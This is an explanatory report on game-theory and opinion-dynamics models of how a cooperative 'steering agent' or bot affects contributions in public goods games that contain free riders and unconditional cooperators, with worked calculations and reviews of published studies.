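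An unconditional cooperator who gives 1 has the same effect on the others as a steering agent that gives 1. In a group with one unconditional cooperator and no free riders, only 2% of high starters are dissatisfied after the first round. Adding a steering agent reduces that to zero, a small gain because the unconditional cooperator has already prevented nearly all the dissatisfaction that the agent could have.

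### When generosity encourages low giving

The same condition has a worse effect on players who give little. Anyone who gives less than 0.4 is satisfied once the others give 0.6 in total. An agent that gives a full token therefore satisfies all of these players by itself, and once satisfied, they learn to give less.

Suppose a conditional cooperator gives 0.2, has a p of 0.2 and plays with three people who give 0.5 each. Under the original rule, p falls to 0.162. If one of the three is a steering agent who gives 1 instead of 0.5, p falls to 0.147. Under the rule as Kulkarni and Brunswicker print it, p falls to 0.048 without the extra half token and to slightly below zero with it. A player who matched the others' average would give more in response to the extra half token.

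This situation is common even in a group without free riders. Each conditional cooperator has a 40% chance of starting below the threshold, so 78% of groups with three of them have at least one low starter. Low starters can still recover because their contributions vary randomly. Someone with a p of 0.2 gives 0.4 or more in roughly one round in five, and if the others are generous in that round, the high contribution earns enough for p to rise. Early generosity thus reinforces whatever a player has just done, so it helps the agent only when that player has given a lot, and hurts it otherwise.

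A group can also settle into a mixture of high and low contributions. If three players give a full token and the fourth, who began as a conditional cooperator, has learned to give nothing, all four are satisfied. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's charts of the two paths pool the contributions of individual players, so some of the low contributions may come from groups in which the others gave a lot. A conditional cooperator who learns to free ride also leaves the group less able to tolerate a true free rider. A group that already contains one can't sustain cooperation if a conditional cooperator stops giving too, unless the steering agent keeps giving.

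The fixed aspiration level is partly responsible. Dev is content with anything above 1.0, even if he earned 1.8 a round earlier. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011), players' aspirations change with experience, and pairs of players learn to cooperate under a wide range of conditions. If Dev's aspiration had risen to 1.5, a payoff of 1.4 would leave him dissatisfied, and he would contribute more. An agent facing players whose aspirations adjust this way might do better by giving generously and then holding back.

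### Whether people learn this way

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the rule on 200 students at Hokkaido University. The students played 20 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 25 yen per round and the same multiplier of 1.6. Half kept the same partners and half got new ones every round. Unlike the simulated players in Ezaki and colleagues' model, all the students could see what everyone in their current group had done in the previous round.

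Contrary to the calculation above, students who had given half their money or less in the previous round gave more when the others had given more. The correlation was 0.33 in fixed groups and 0.21 in groups that changed every round. For students who had given more than half, it was 0.42 and 0.12 respectively. Low givers generally gave less than high givers, but they still appeared to respond to generosity by giving more, which would help a steering agent. These correlations cannot prove that the others' contributions caused the response, particularly in fixed groups, where members have influenced one another for many rounds.

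Horita and colleagues also compared how well several models fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the best model for fixed groups, players respond directly to the others' contributions and to their own previous contribution. The Bush-Mosteller rule outperformed that model only when partners changed every round. Kulkarni and Brunswicker simulated fixed groups, so their players follow a rule that is at most second best for that situation.

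The aspiration level that best fit the students' contributions also differs from the one Kulkarni and Brunswicker used. It was below 10 yen, the least anyone could earn in a round, which is below 0.4 in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's units, and they used 1.0. A player with an aspiration that low is satisfied with every outcome, so the agent has no disappointment to prevent. Its contributions only affect how quickly high givers come to give more and low givers to give less. The calculated limit of one free rider would not apply to these students.

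There is some evidence from other experiments that generosity reduces contributions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), most language-model agents gave less as the number of generous agents in their group increased, although some of them stopped because the group had already reached its target. In groups of people, however, Mutzner and colleagues found much the same gradual decline in contributions whether a bot gave everything, matched the others or gave nothing.

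### Later simulations that vary the mix

Ezaki and colleagues added free riders to their own simulation. They cite experiments in which between 2.5% and 33% of participants never gave, and they replaced up to half of the learning players with players who never gave. The remaining players still gave more after rounds in which others had given more, and this pattern was not much weaker than before. This suggests that free riders do not stop the others from responding, which would help a steering agent. But the test concerned how contributions vary with the others' giving, and a group can keep that pattern while its contributions fall towards zero.

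More recent simulations mix different kinds of player, but they usually study how cooperation evolves and include no agent whose goal is to raise it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) lists several that combine two learning rules in one population. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026), the mix changes as more successful strategies spread, and hump-shaped contributors can coexist with unconditional cooperators.

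*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of composition. In its simulation, 10,000 players on a grid each chose whether to cooperate or defect with four neighbours. Some players used Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation, including its effect on later rounds. The others followed a fixed rule and cooperated only if their neighbourhood contained a certain number of cooperators. When everyone used Q-learning, about 47% cooperated.

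If the required number is zero, the players with the fixed rule are unconditional cooperators. Adding them raised overall cooperation, but the learners cooperated less than they had on their own, and less still as the number of unconditional cooperators grew. The learners had learned that they could defect without losing their neighbours' cooperation. A count of all cooperators would overstate the unconditional cooperators' influence on the learners because it would include the unconditional cooperators themselves.

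When the fixed-rule players instead required three cooperators in a neighbourhood of five, counting themselves, a small share of them made the learners more cooperative. The learners gained in the long run by keeping their neighbours above the threshold, so in effect, self-interested players learned to steer conditional cooperators. Overall cooperation peaked when about 30% of the population followed the fixed rule. Beyond roughly 40%, the fixed-rule players mostly had one another as neighbours, too few of them cooperated to meet the requirement, and the learners stopped cooperating too. This decline did not require free riders. When the requirement rose to four, conditional cooperators could be as hard to steer as free riders, since the fixed-rule players mostly defected from the start and the learners cooperated less as the share of fixed-rule players increased.

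## What simple models predict when some players never change

Rules in which players respond directly to one another's contributions, like the one that best fitted Horita and colleagues' fixed groups, are simple enough to solve by hand. We can therefore calculate how much each player who never changes reduces the steering agent's effect.

### Where contributions settle

Of the four players from the first section, Ana is now the steering agent and always gives 1, Dev is a free rider and always gives 0, and Ben and Carla each match the average that the other three gave in the previous round. Ben and Carla end up giving 0.5, whatever they give at first. Each of them then sees contributions of 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5, so neither changes. If Ana always gives 0.6 instead, they end up giving 0.3.

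The general formula, like the other figures in this subsection and the next, is a new calculation and not a published result, though it uses the same mathematics as the opinion models described below. A group has N players. One is the steering agent, who gives s, and U are unconditional cooperators, who give 1. K are conditional cooperators, who give b times the average of the other N − 1 players. Any remaining players are free riders. Once contributions stop changing, every conditional cooperator gives the same amount, c, and sees K − 1 others doing so:

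c = b × [s + U + (K − 1)c] ÷ (N − 1)

Solving for c gives the resting point:

c = b(s + U) ÷ [N − 1 − b(K − 1)]

Each extra unit the agent gives raises the other players' total by Kb ÷ [N − 1 − b(K − 1)], the marginal effect of steering. The table shows how much the other three players in a group of four give in total.

| The other three players | b = 1, agent gives 0 | b = 1, agent gives 1 | Rise | b = 0.8, agent gives 0 | b = 0.8, agent gives 1 | Rise |
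|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditional cooperators | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Two conditional cooperators, one free rider | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Two conditional cooperators, one unconditional cooperator | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| One conditional cooperator, two free riders | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One conditional cooperator, one of each fixed type | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
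| One conditional cooperator, two unconditional cooperators | 2.67 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 0.27 |

Free riders and unconditional cooperators reduce the marginal effect by the same amount, because neither responds to anyone. They differ only in their effect on the level of contributions. With exact matching, if the agent gives nothing, the others' contributions settle at 2 tokens in a group with one unconditional cooperator and at zero in a group with one free rider.

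The first replacement of a matcher with a fixed player reduces the agent's influence the most. One more token from the agent raises the others' contributions in the next round by 1 token with three exact matchers, 0.67 with two and 0.33 with one. The matchers then respond to one another's increases, which raises the gain to 3 with three matchers and to 1 with two. With one matcher, the gain stays at 0.33 because there is no other matcher to respond to. Each replacement therefore removes one player's response and also weakens the feedback among any remaining matchers. The last section's calculations for learning players left out this feedback, so their single-round gains fell only in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

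Random groups are therefore much harder to steer than groups of only conditional cooperators. This example assumes that 62% of people are conditional cooperators, as in Thöni and Volk's review, and that the rest never change their contributions. With exact matching, the agent's marginal effect averages 1.24 across random groups, compared with 3 when all three other members are conditional cooperators. With b = 0.8, it averages 0.80 instead of 1.71.

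Weak responses from conditional cooperators can reduce the agent's marginal effect as much as a free rider does. The average slope in the Prague experiment was about 0.49. With a slope of b = 0.5, the marginal effect is 0.75 when all three others are conditional cooperators, which is smaller than it would be with two exact matchers and a free rider.

With exact matching, conditional cooperators end up giving the average of what the fixed players give, counting the agent as one of them. Ana always gives 1 and Dev always gives 0, so Ben and Carla end up giving 0.5. In a group of 100 with 20 free riders and 79 exact matchers, an agent who gives 1 gets each matcher to give only 1/21, or about 0.05, which adds up to about 3.8 tokens across all 79 matchers.

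Free riders and unconditional cooperators are no longer equivalent if the conditional cooperators' responses are not linear. Suppose Ben and Carla each give 0.2 more than the others' average, up to a maximum of 1. If Dev is an unconditional cooperator, they reach the maximum once the agent gives 0.4, and giving more doesn't raise their contributions further. If Dev is a free rider, they never reach it. The difference is larger with hump-shaped contributors. One who starts to give less once the others' average passes half the endowment will give more as the agent gives more if the other two players are free riders, but less if they are unconditional cooperators.

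### What the agent adds to an ordinary group

The marginal effect compares an agent that gives more with the same agent giving less. Kulkarni and Brunswicker instead compared their agent with a fourth conditional cooperator in the same seat. The next table applies their comparison to an agent who always gives 1 and shows the long-run gain in the other three players' total.

| The other three players | b = 1 | b = 0.8 |
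|---|---|---|
| Three conditional cooperators | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| Two conditional cooperators, one free rider | 1 | 0.73 |
| Two conditional cooperators, one unconditional cooperator | 0 | 0.31 |

The figure of 1.5 tokens assumes that contributions start at an average of 0.5. Four exact matchers converge on their starting average, so without the agent the other three would keep giving a total of 1.5 tokens, and with it they give 3.

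By this measure, an unconditional cooperator reduces the agent's value far more than a free rider does. A single unconditional cooperator eventually raises exact matchers' contributions to 1, so the agent only speeds this up. When people give less than they see others give, the unconditional cooperator cannot raise their contributions all the way to 1, and the agent still adds some value.

Free riders also determine how long the effect of an early push lasts. If an agent brings three exact matchers up to 1 and then starts matching too, all four will keep giving 1 indefinitely. If one of the other three is a free rider instead, the remaining players' contributions fall by a third each round, reaching 13% of their starting level after five rounds. Imperfect matching causes a decline even without free riders. With b = 0.8, contributions fall by a fifth each round. Players who only match others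 cannot sustain an early gain alongside one free rider, as the learning players of the last section could.

### Stubborn members in models of opinion

Sociologists and mathematicians have studied the same arithmetic as a model of opinions. In DeGroot's model of 1974, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the members' opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, let the conditions that shaped people's first opinions keep influencing them in every later round, with DeGroot's model as the limiting case in which that influence vanishes. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the opinion y of member i changes as follows:

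yᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − θᵢ) × (weighted average of opinions at time t) + θᵢ × yᵢ(0)

The number θ measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who only averages to 1 for someone who never moves. A free rider has a θ of 1 and an opinion of 0, an unconditional cooperator has a θ of 1 and an opinion of 1, and an exact matcher has a θ of 0. Someone who gives 80% of the others' average has a θ of 0.2 and an anchor at 0, which in this model makes them four parts exact matcher and one part free rider. This is why the figures for b = 0.8 are lower even in groups with no free riders.

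A lemma in *Intransigence or compromise* covers groups in which everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. If at least one member is at all stubborn, opinions settle, and each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. The initial opinions of members whose θ is 0 get no weight. So if the group contains a stubborn member, a steering agent gains nothing in the long run by persuading exact matchers to start high. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) treats the fully stubborn members as fixed boundary values and analyses how their opinions spread through the rest of the network, much as fixed temperatures at the ends of a metal rod determine the temperatures in between.

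Ben and Carla see everyone's average, but in a larger network people may deal with one acquaintance at a time. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues model this case in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010). Regular agents meet someone at random and move part of the way towards that person's opinion, while stubborn agents never move. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a regular agent's expected opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions.

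The weights are easiest to understand if people copy each other completely. We can then trace Ben's current opinion back to the person he copied last, the person they had copied before then, and so on until we reach someone who never copies. Each stubborn agent's weight is the probability that the trail ends with them. In Ben's group the trail may pass through Carla, but it is equally likely to end with Ana or Dev, so the average is again 0.5.

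Position matters when people are not all connected to one another. Acemoglu and colleagues place four people in a line, with a stubborn 0 at one end and a stubborn 1 at the other. The person next to the 0 averages one third, and the person next to the 1 averages two thirds. A steering agent can therefore gain influence by being better connected than the free riders. In some large, well-mixed networks, however, a stubborn agent has nearly the same influence on most people, wherever those people are.

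Opinions in this model can also keep moving widely around their averages. If a regular agent is influenced by one stubborn agent with opinion 0 and another with opinion 1, its opinion never settles. If each meeting moves its opinion halfway towards the other person's, that opinion is eventually equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A short experiment on such a group could easily find a large effect of steering, or none, by chance. If all the stubborn agents who influence a person hold the same opinion, that person's opinion settles on it. Conditional cooperators therefore settle on the steering agent's opinion when it is the only stubborn agent, but their opinions keep changing if the group also includes a single free rider.

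All of these models assume that people listen to everyone they are connected to, however different their opinions are. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) also covers models in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. In simulations of one such model, the number of separate camps that formed depended in a complicated and counterintuitive way on the number of stubborn agents and on how different an opinion could be before people ignored it. If contributors behave this way, an agent that gives everything might influence low givers less than one that gives only slightly more than they do.

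Friedkin and Johnsen warn that evidence of people responding to the mean opinion of their peers does not show that they are conforming to a norm, since the same effect appears in groups whose members settle on widely different opinions. Similarly, an agent may raise contributions in a public goods game without anyone coming to believe that they ought to give.

### Chains of thresholds

In the averaging model, every extra token moves the conditional cooperators a little, but many real decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to join a strike. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. People with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, act even if nobody else does.

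His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Chance alone can produce such gaps. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them have no instigator, and another 14% have exactly one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So at most one person riots in just over half of all crowds. A steering agent could supply the missing instigator, but it would still need someone with a threshold of 1 to follow it.

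The same reasoning applies to a small group deciding whether to contribute. These examples are also new calculations. Suppose a steering agent has four followers with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the agent gives, all five end up giving; if it doesn't, nobody does. If a free rider replaces the follower with threshold 2, the agent and the follower with threshold 1 still give, but the next follower is waiting for three givers, so the group stops at two. Replacing the follower with threshold 4 instead does much less harm, because the other three followers still join, making four givers.

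An unconditional cooperator can have the opposite effect. If it replaces the follower with threshold 1, the group stays at one giver without the agent, because the others wait for at least two. With the agent, all five give. The table shows how many of the four others give, without and with steering, for every possible replacement.

| Threshold replaced | Free rider, without → with steering | Rise | Unconditional cooperator, without → with steering | Rise |
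|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 → 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 2 → 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 → 2 | 2 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 → 3 | 3 | 4 → 4 | 0 |

If we don't know whom they replace, free riders and unconditional cooperators reduce the agent's effect equally, from 4 to an average of 1.5 across the four rows. In a particular group, the two types can differ completely. Free riders do the most harm when they replace someone who would have followed early. With unconditional cooperators, the agent has the most effect when they replace an early follower, and is unnecessary when they replace the most hesitant one.

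When conditional cooperators respond smoothly, unconditional cooperators are substitutes for the steering agent. In the averaging formula, their contributions and the agent's add up, so either can replace the other, and neither makes the other's tokens more effective. Threshold responses can make them complements. In the first row of the table, the agent gets no followers if a free rider replaces the unconditional cooperator, and the unconditional cooperator gets none without the agent, but together they bring in all three remaining players. Thresholds do not always have this effect, as the last row shows. There must be a threshold that the two can meet together but neither can meet alone.

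An influential agent may keep a chain of cooperation going without help, despite some gaps in the followers' thresholds. Granovetter considers people who give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. If the followers count the agent as two givers, replacing the follower with threshold 1 with a free rider no longer stops the chain. The follower with threshold 2 joins at once, and the other two join after that.

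### Large populations with people who never join

Granovetter's equation for large groups is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r is the share of people who are acting and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. He gives people who would never join a threshold of 100%. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, object that this implies such people would join if everyone else did. They separate the population into A people who certainly act, C who may act and a remainder who never do, which changes the equation to

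R(t + 1) = A + C × F(R(t))

R is now the number of people acting. In the public goods game, the three groups correspond to unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and free riders. A includes a steering agent who gives.

If thresholds are evenly spread from zero to the whole population, this equation reduces to the averaging model. With 20 people who always act, 20 who never do and 60 whose thresholds are evenly spread, half the population ends up acting. This equals the share of certain actors among the 40 people who never change. In a large group with evenly spread thresholds, individual jumps add up to a smooth response, so researchers cannot infer from a smoothly rising average that individuals respond smoothly. Whether individuals jump or respond smoothly matters mainly in small groups and in large groups whose thresholds cluster.

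When thresholds cluster, a small change in their spread can cause a large change in how many people act. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the number of people who act rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. An agent that knew only the average threshold could not tell whether it was in a group where about six people would act or one where nearly everyone would.

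Wiedermann and colleagues also simulated people who respond only to their neighbours in a network. Everyone who might act had the same threshold, expressed as a share of their neighbours.

| Share of neighbours needed | 44% never act | Everyone might act |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Widespread action once about 5% certainly act | Widespread action, with slightly fewer certain actors |
| 50% | No chain reaction | Widespread action with enough certain actors |
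| 80% | No chain reaction | No chain reaction |

In the middle row, the people who never act prevent a chain reaction, and adding more people who are certain to act does not restore it. A likely reason is that even if everyone willing to act did so, only 56% of a typical person's neighbours would be acting, barely more than the half required. Many people would have fewer willing neighbours than that. When people need fewer acting neighbours before they join in, the same share of free riders limits how far action can spread but does not prevent it from starting. This 44% share is well above the shares of free riders measured in most public goods experiments, so the simulation does not show that realistic numbers would also block a chain reaction.

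### When giving makes others' giving worthwhile

Thresholds describe when people act but don't explain why they wait. One reason is that the benefit of a contribution can depend on how much others have already given. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) builds on this dependence. It defines a critical mass as a small part of a population that makes large contributions while most people do little or nothing. In the model, people decide one after another, know what others have contributed, and give only if they benefit from doing so.

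If each contribution adds the same amount to the public good, people who care only about their own payoff ignore what others contribute. The standard public goods game works this way, because a token returns 0.4 to its giver however much is already in the pool. In this game, the agent therefore depends on people who respond to others' contributions for some reason other than their own payoff.

Outside the laboratory, the return on each additional contribution often changes. Oliver and colleagues describe residents who call the city about a pothole. In a well-off neighbourhood, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70% and the third to 80%. Suppose each resident values a repair at five times the trouble of calling. Two residents will call, because the expected benefit of a third call is only half the trouble of making it. If a steering agent makes the first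 call, only one resident will call, just as if an unconditional cooperator had called first.

In their example of a poor neighbourhood, returns increase as more people call. The first 20 calls give a 1% chance of a repair, the next 20 raise it to 10% and another 20 raise it to 90%. Suppose a repair is worth 30 times the trouble of calling. Nobody gains by calling early, but calls in the third group of 20 are worth making on average. If 20 residents always call, a steering agent who organizes 20 more callers can get the rest to join in. Without those 20 residents, the same effort gives only a 1% chance of a repair. Everyone else is equally selfish in both neighbourhoods, so the shape of the returns determines whether unconditional cooperators replace the agent or help it.

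Oliver and colleagues give an example of what it costs to start such a process. A neighbourhood needs $100,000 for a legal case to keep its school open, and a homeowner called Jones would lose $30,000 if it closed. A $10,000 contribution from Jones raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him, so he loses $9,532. But if his contribution leads others to give the remaining $90,000, he gains $20,000. A contributor who at first looked irrational may therefore be, in their words, "a role model or organizer". Jones's gain depends on his neighbours having enough interest and money to keep contributing, and free riders among them could stop the process.

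An agreement can remove some of that risk. If residents commit money that the fund will return unless everyone pays, each can count on the whole group's effect instead of only their own. With $100,000 committed this way, Jones would need to value the school at just over $10,000 to join, compared with $641,026 without the agreement. A free rider would not sign, so the group would have to raise the full amount from the others, but it would learn this before anyone lost money.

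When returns diminish, a steering agent may do better to wait before giving. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, total contributions were as much as 20% to 30% lower when the most interested people gave first than when they gave last, because their early gifts removed the reason for less interested people to give. They mention donors who promise to match smaller gifts as a practical solution. A steering agent could make the same promise, but an unconditional cooperator cannot hold back because it gives regardless of what others do.

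Oliver and Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups are more likely to contain a critical mass, so they should act more often if the cost of the good hardly rises with the number of people who share it. This advantage grows when members differ widely. If 2% of people are unconditional cooperators, the chance of finding at least one rises from 6% among three other members to 86% among 99. If 20% are free riders, those 99 people would also include about 20 of them, who would hold contributions down in the averaging model. Where a chain needs only a few early givers, most of the free riders might make no difference until nearly everyone else had joined.

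## Evolutionary models of bots among players who change strategy

Most of the models so far assume that a free rider stays a free rider. In evolutionary game theory, players copy strategies that earn more, so the mix of strategies in the group is a result of the model rather than an input. A steering agent in such a population may convert free riders, but it may also create more of them by making free riding more profitable.

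### How players copy

Many of these models use the Fermi rule. A player compares their own payoff with that of another player, chosen at random, and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 ÷ [1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))]

The number β is the imitation strength. In the worked round from the first section, Ana earned 0.8 and Dev earned 1.8. If β is 0.1, Ana copies Dev with a probability of 52%. If β is 10, she almost certainly copies him.

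A bot with a fixed strategy changes what players who change strategy earn, and if they copy bots as well as people, it also gives them another example to copy. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) calls these effects the payoff channel and the imitation channel. Generous bots do well in some models and badly in others largely because the models differ in which channel they include and how strong it is.

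### Bots that always give and bots that mimic

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated 1,024 players in groups of five over 10,000 generations. Each player had a probability of contributing one token. Players who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes. Bots replaced a share ρ of each player's groupmates. They left no copies, so they could influence players only through payoffs.

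Bots that always contributed neither increased the players' contributions nor lowered the multiplier at which cooperation evolved, because they left the advantage of free riding unchanged. In the first section's game, a token costs Dev 0.6 after his own return, whatever the others do, and a generous bot raises his payoff by 0.4 whether he contributes or not. When players could instead set the bots' behaviour, they evolved to make the bots contribute but kept their own tokens.

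Only bots that mimicked the player changed what paid. If a player has k groupmates and a share ρ of them are mimics, that player's token brings in another ρk tokens. The pool grows by 1 + ρk tokens, which the game multiplies by r and divides among k + 1 people. Contributing therefore pays when

r ≥ (k + 1) ÷ (ρk + 1)

In a group of five, the required multiplier is 5 without mimics, 2.5 with one and 1.67 with two. In the four-player game, one mimic lowers the requirement to 2 and two lower it to 1.33. The multiplier in that game is 1.6, so Dev needs two mimics, just as he needed two players to respond to him in the first section.

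These mimics have an advantage over real bots because each copies a single player, in the same round and without error. A bot in an ordinary group faces several people at once. Suppose the bots instead match the average of the other three players, and Dev starts to give one token every round. According to a calculation made for this report, one such bot would eventually add a third of a token per round, and two would add one token between them. With two bots, Dev gets back 0.8 tokens for each token he gives, so he still loses. All three of his groupmates would have to be matching bots before he gained by giving.

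### When players can copy the bots

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who can copy bots too. Players meet in pairs, and each cooperates or defects. "Samaritan" bots always cooperate, while "Discriminatory" bots cooperate only with cooperators. Samaritan bots promoted more cooperation than Discriminatory bots when imitation was weak, but less when it was strong.

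Their formulas separate the two channels, so we can calculate an example. Suppose there are 100 people and 10 bots, and helping costs 1 and is worth 2 to the person helped. Cooperators then earn 1.02 less per meeting than free riders with Samaritan bots, and 0.83 less with Discriminatory bots. But people can still copy the Samaritan bots, and the formulas favour cooperation as long as β is below 0.31. At that value, a player has a 58% chance of copying someone who earned 1 more. Above it, cooperators' lower earnings outweigh the effect of people copying the bots.

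People in this model cannot imitate discriminatory bots, because they can only always cooperate or always defect. The bots must instead make cooperation more rewarding than defection, which takes 102 bots for 100 people in this example.

Cooperative bots can also reduce cooperation. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) compared fully mixed populations, in which everyone meets everyone, with a grid on which each player has eight neighbours. When imitation was weak, bots that mostly cooperated raised cooperation in both settings. When imitation was very strong, they had no effect in the fully mixed population, and on the grid they broke up cooperation that the players would otherwise have sustained.

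Cooperators on a grid can survive without bots by forming clusters in which they mainly help one another. A free rider beside a few generous bots earns more than these cooperators, so neighbours copy the free rider. Where the temptation to defect was already too strong for clusters to survive, bots raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when half the population were bots.

The harm disappeared after a small change to the model. When every bot cooperated 90% of the time and players could copy that probability, a bot that happened to defect could earn more than the free riders around it. Some players then copied the bots' 90% strategy, while others became pure free riders. Because the prediction depends on such a detail, it is weak evidence about how generous bots would affect people.

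### Bots that respond to reputation

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, gave players a third strategy, helping only people with a good reputation. After a player decides whether to help, an observer uses a social norm to label that player good or bad, and everyone learns the label. Under the stern judging norm, people earn a good reputation by helping a good person or refusing a bad one. Under simple standing, only refusing a good person earns a bad reputation.

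Free riding dominated a population of 100 players when helping was worth twice its cost. Replacing about 4 or 5 players with bots that discriminated by reputation was enough to produce high cooperation under both norms. When helping was worth only 1.1 times its cost, about 15 bots were needed.

Other bots in the same model did much worse. Free riders exploited bots that always helped, and cooperation among the remaining players hardly changed. A small share of bots that never helped destroyed cooperation under every norm, even when helping was very valuable. Bots that never helped therefore had a much larger effect than bots that always helped, whereas in the averaging model of the previous section, a free rider and an unconditional cooperator reduced the marginal effect of steering equally.

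Such a small number of discriminating bots is enough because players can become discriminators too. Discriminating benefits a player only once enough others do it, and the bots provide the first few discriminators. When Pires and Santos prevented players from copying the bots, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, since players could still copy one another. Players' ability to adopt the discriminating strategy probably explains much of the difference from Booker and colleagues' model, in which people could not adopt it.

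The result also depends on how people judge a refusal to help. Under a norm called shunning, people earn a good reputation only by helping someone who has one, so a bot that refuses to help a free rider damages its own reputation. Discriminating bots had little effect under this norm unless everyone always regarded them as good. If everyone always regarded them as bad, small numbers of them still increased cooperation under the other norms, but larger numbers reduced it again. A steering agent that withholds help therefore needs others to understand why.

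### How many bots a network needs

Fu and colleagues place bots at random on a network in which everyone has k neighbours. At each step, one player copies a neighbour, and is more likely to copy one who earned more. In the main version, players never copy bots. Helping costs c and gives the other person b. The table shows what a player earns from each kind of neighbour.

| | Cooperator | Free rider | Reciprocating bot | Neutral bot |
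|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c | b − c | 0 |
| Player free rides | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reciprocating bot treats each player as that player treats it, while a neutral bot has no effect on anyone's payoff. Without bots, selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k. If it is smaller, the minimum share of reciprocating bots is

p = [(c/b)k − 1] ÷ (k − 1)

For neutral bots, the minimum is the one for reciprocating bots divided by c/b. With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, c/b is 0.5, so the minimum is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 33%, for reciprocating bots and 67% for neutral ones.

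The formula can be rearranged as b[1 + p(k − 1)] > ck. A cooperator bears a cost c for each of k neighbours. The network's clustering provides the equivalent of one benefit b in return, and each reciprocating bot among the other k − 1 neighbours provides another. When a third of the network are bots, one of the other three neighbours is a bot on average, so two benefits of 2 exactly cover four costs of 1. Hintze and Adami's condition has almost the same form, with mimics in place of reciprocating bots. Neutral bots return nothing, but they reduce the number of neighbours for whom a cooperator bears a cost. The neighbour who copies a cooperator is always a person, and with 67% neutral bots, one of the other three neighbours is also a person on average. The cooperator then bears a cost for only two neighbours, which a single benefit of 2 covers.

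These minimums mark the point at which cooperation exceeds 50%, the level that random copying alone would produce. Adding fewer bots than this also raises cooperation. The next table applies Fu and colleagues' approximate formula to the same example, using their network of 800 and weak selection strength of 0.002.

| Reciprocating bots | Cooperation among the other players |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
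| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 59% | 66% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 55% |

Cooperation peaks at about 59% because players can copy only other people. A player with four human neighbours can choose a successful one to copy, but a player with three bots and one human neighbour can copy only that person, whatever they earn. As bots fill the network, more players are in this position, so payoffs matter less and cooperation drifts back towards 50%, even though cooperating brings high payoffs. The bots also separate cooperators who would have supported one another. Fu and colleagues warn that the approximation becomes less accurate once bots outnumber people.

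With a smaller cost (c/b of about 0.29), the peak falls at a bot share between 40% and 50% in both the formula and their simulations. They also found a threshold and a peak in simulations with bots run by language models. All of these shares are far larger than one steering agent could supply, so a planner would have to replace a large part of the population. Experiments with network bots among real people have instead used the bots for tasks such as recommending that people make or break ties.

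### Conditional cooperators who shut out free riders

Conditional cooperators can sometimes defeat free riders without any bots. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, put players on a grid where each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A conditional cooperator contributes to a group only if enough of the other members are willing to cooperate. The most cautious type requires all four to be willing.

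Without conditional cooperators, cooperation died out when the multiplier was below about 3.75. When the most cautious type of conditional cooperator was present, free riders died out even at a multiplier of 1.05. Cautious players next to a free rider contribute nothing to the groups that include the free rider, but they still contribute to their other groups. They form a ring around the free riders, who earn almost nothing and gradually disappear as the ring shrinks. Less cautious conditional cooperators fared badly at such low multipliers because free riders could still exploit them.

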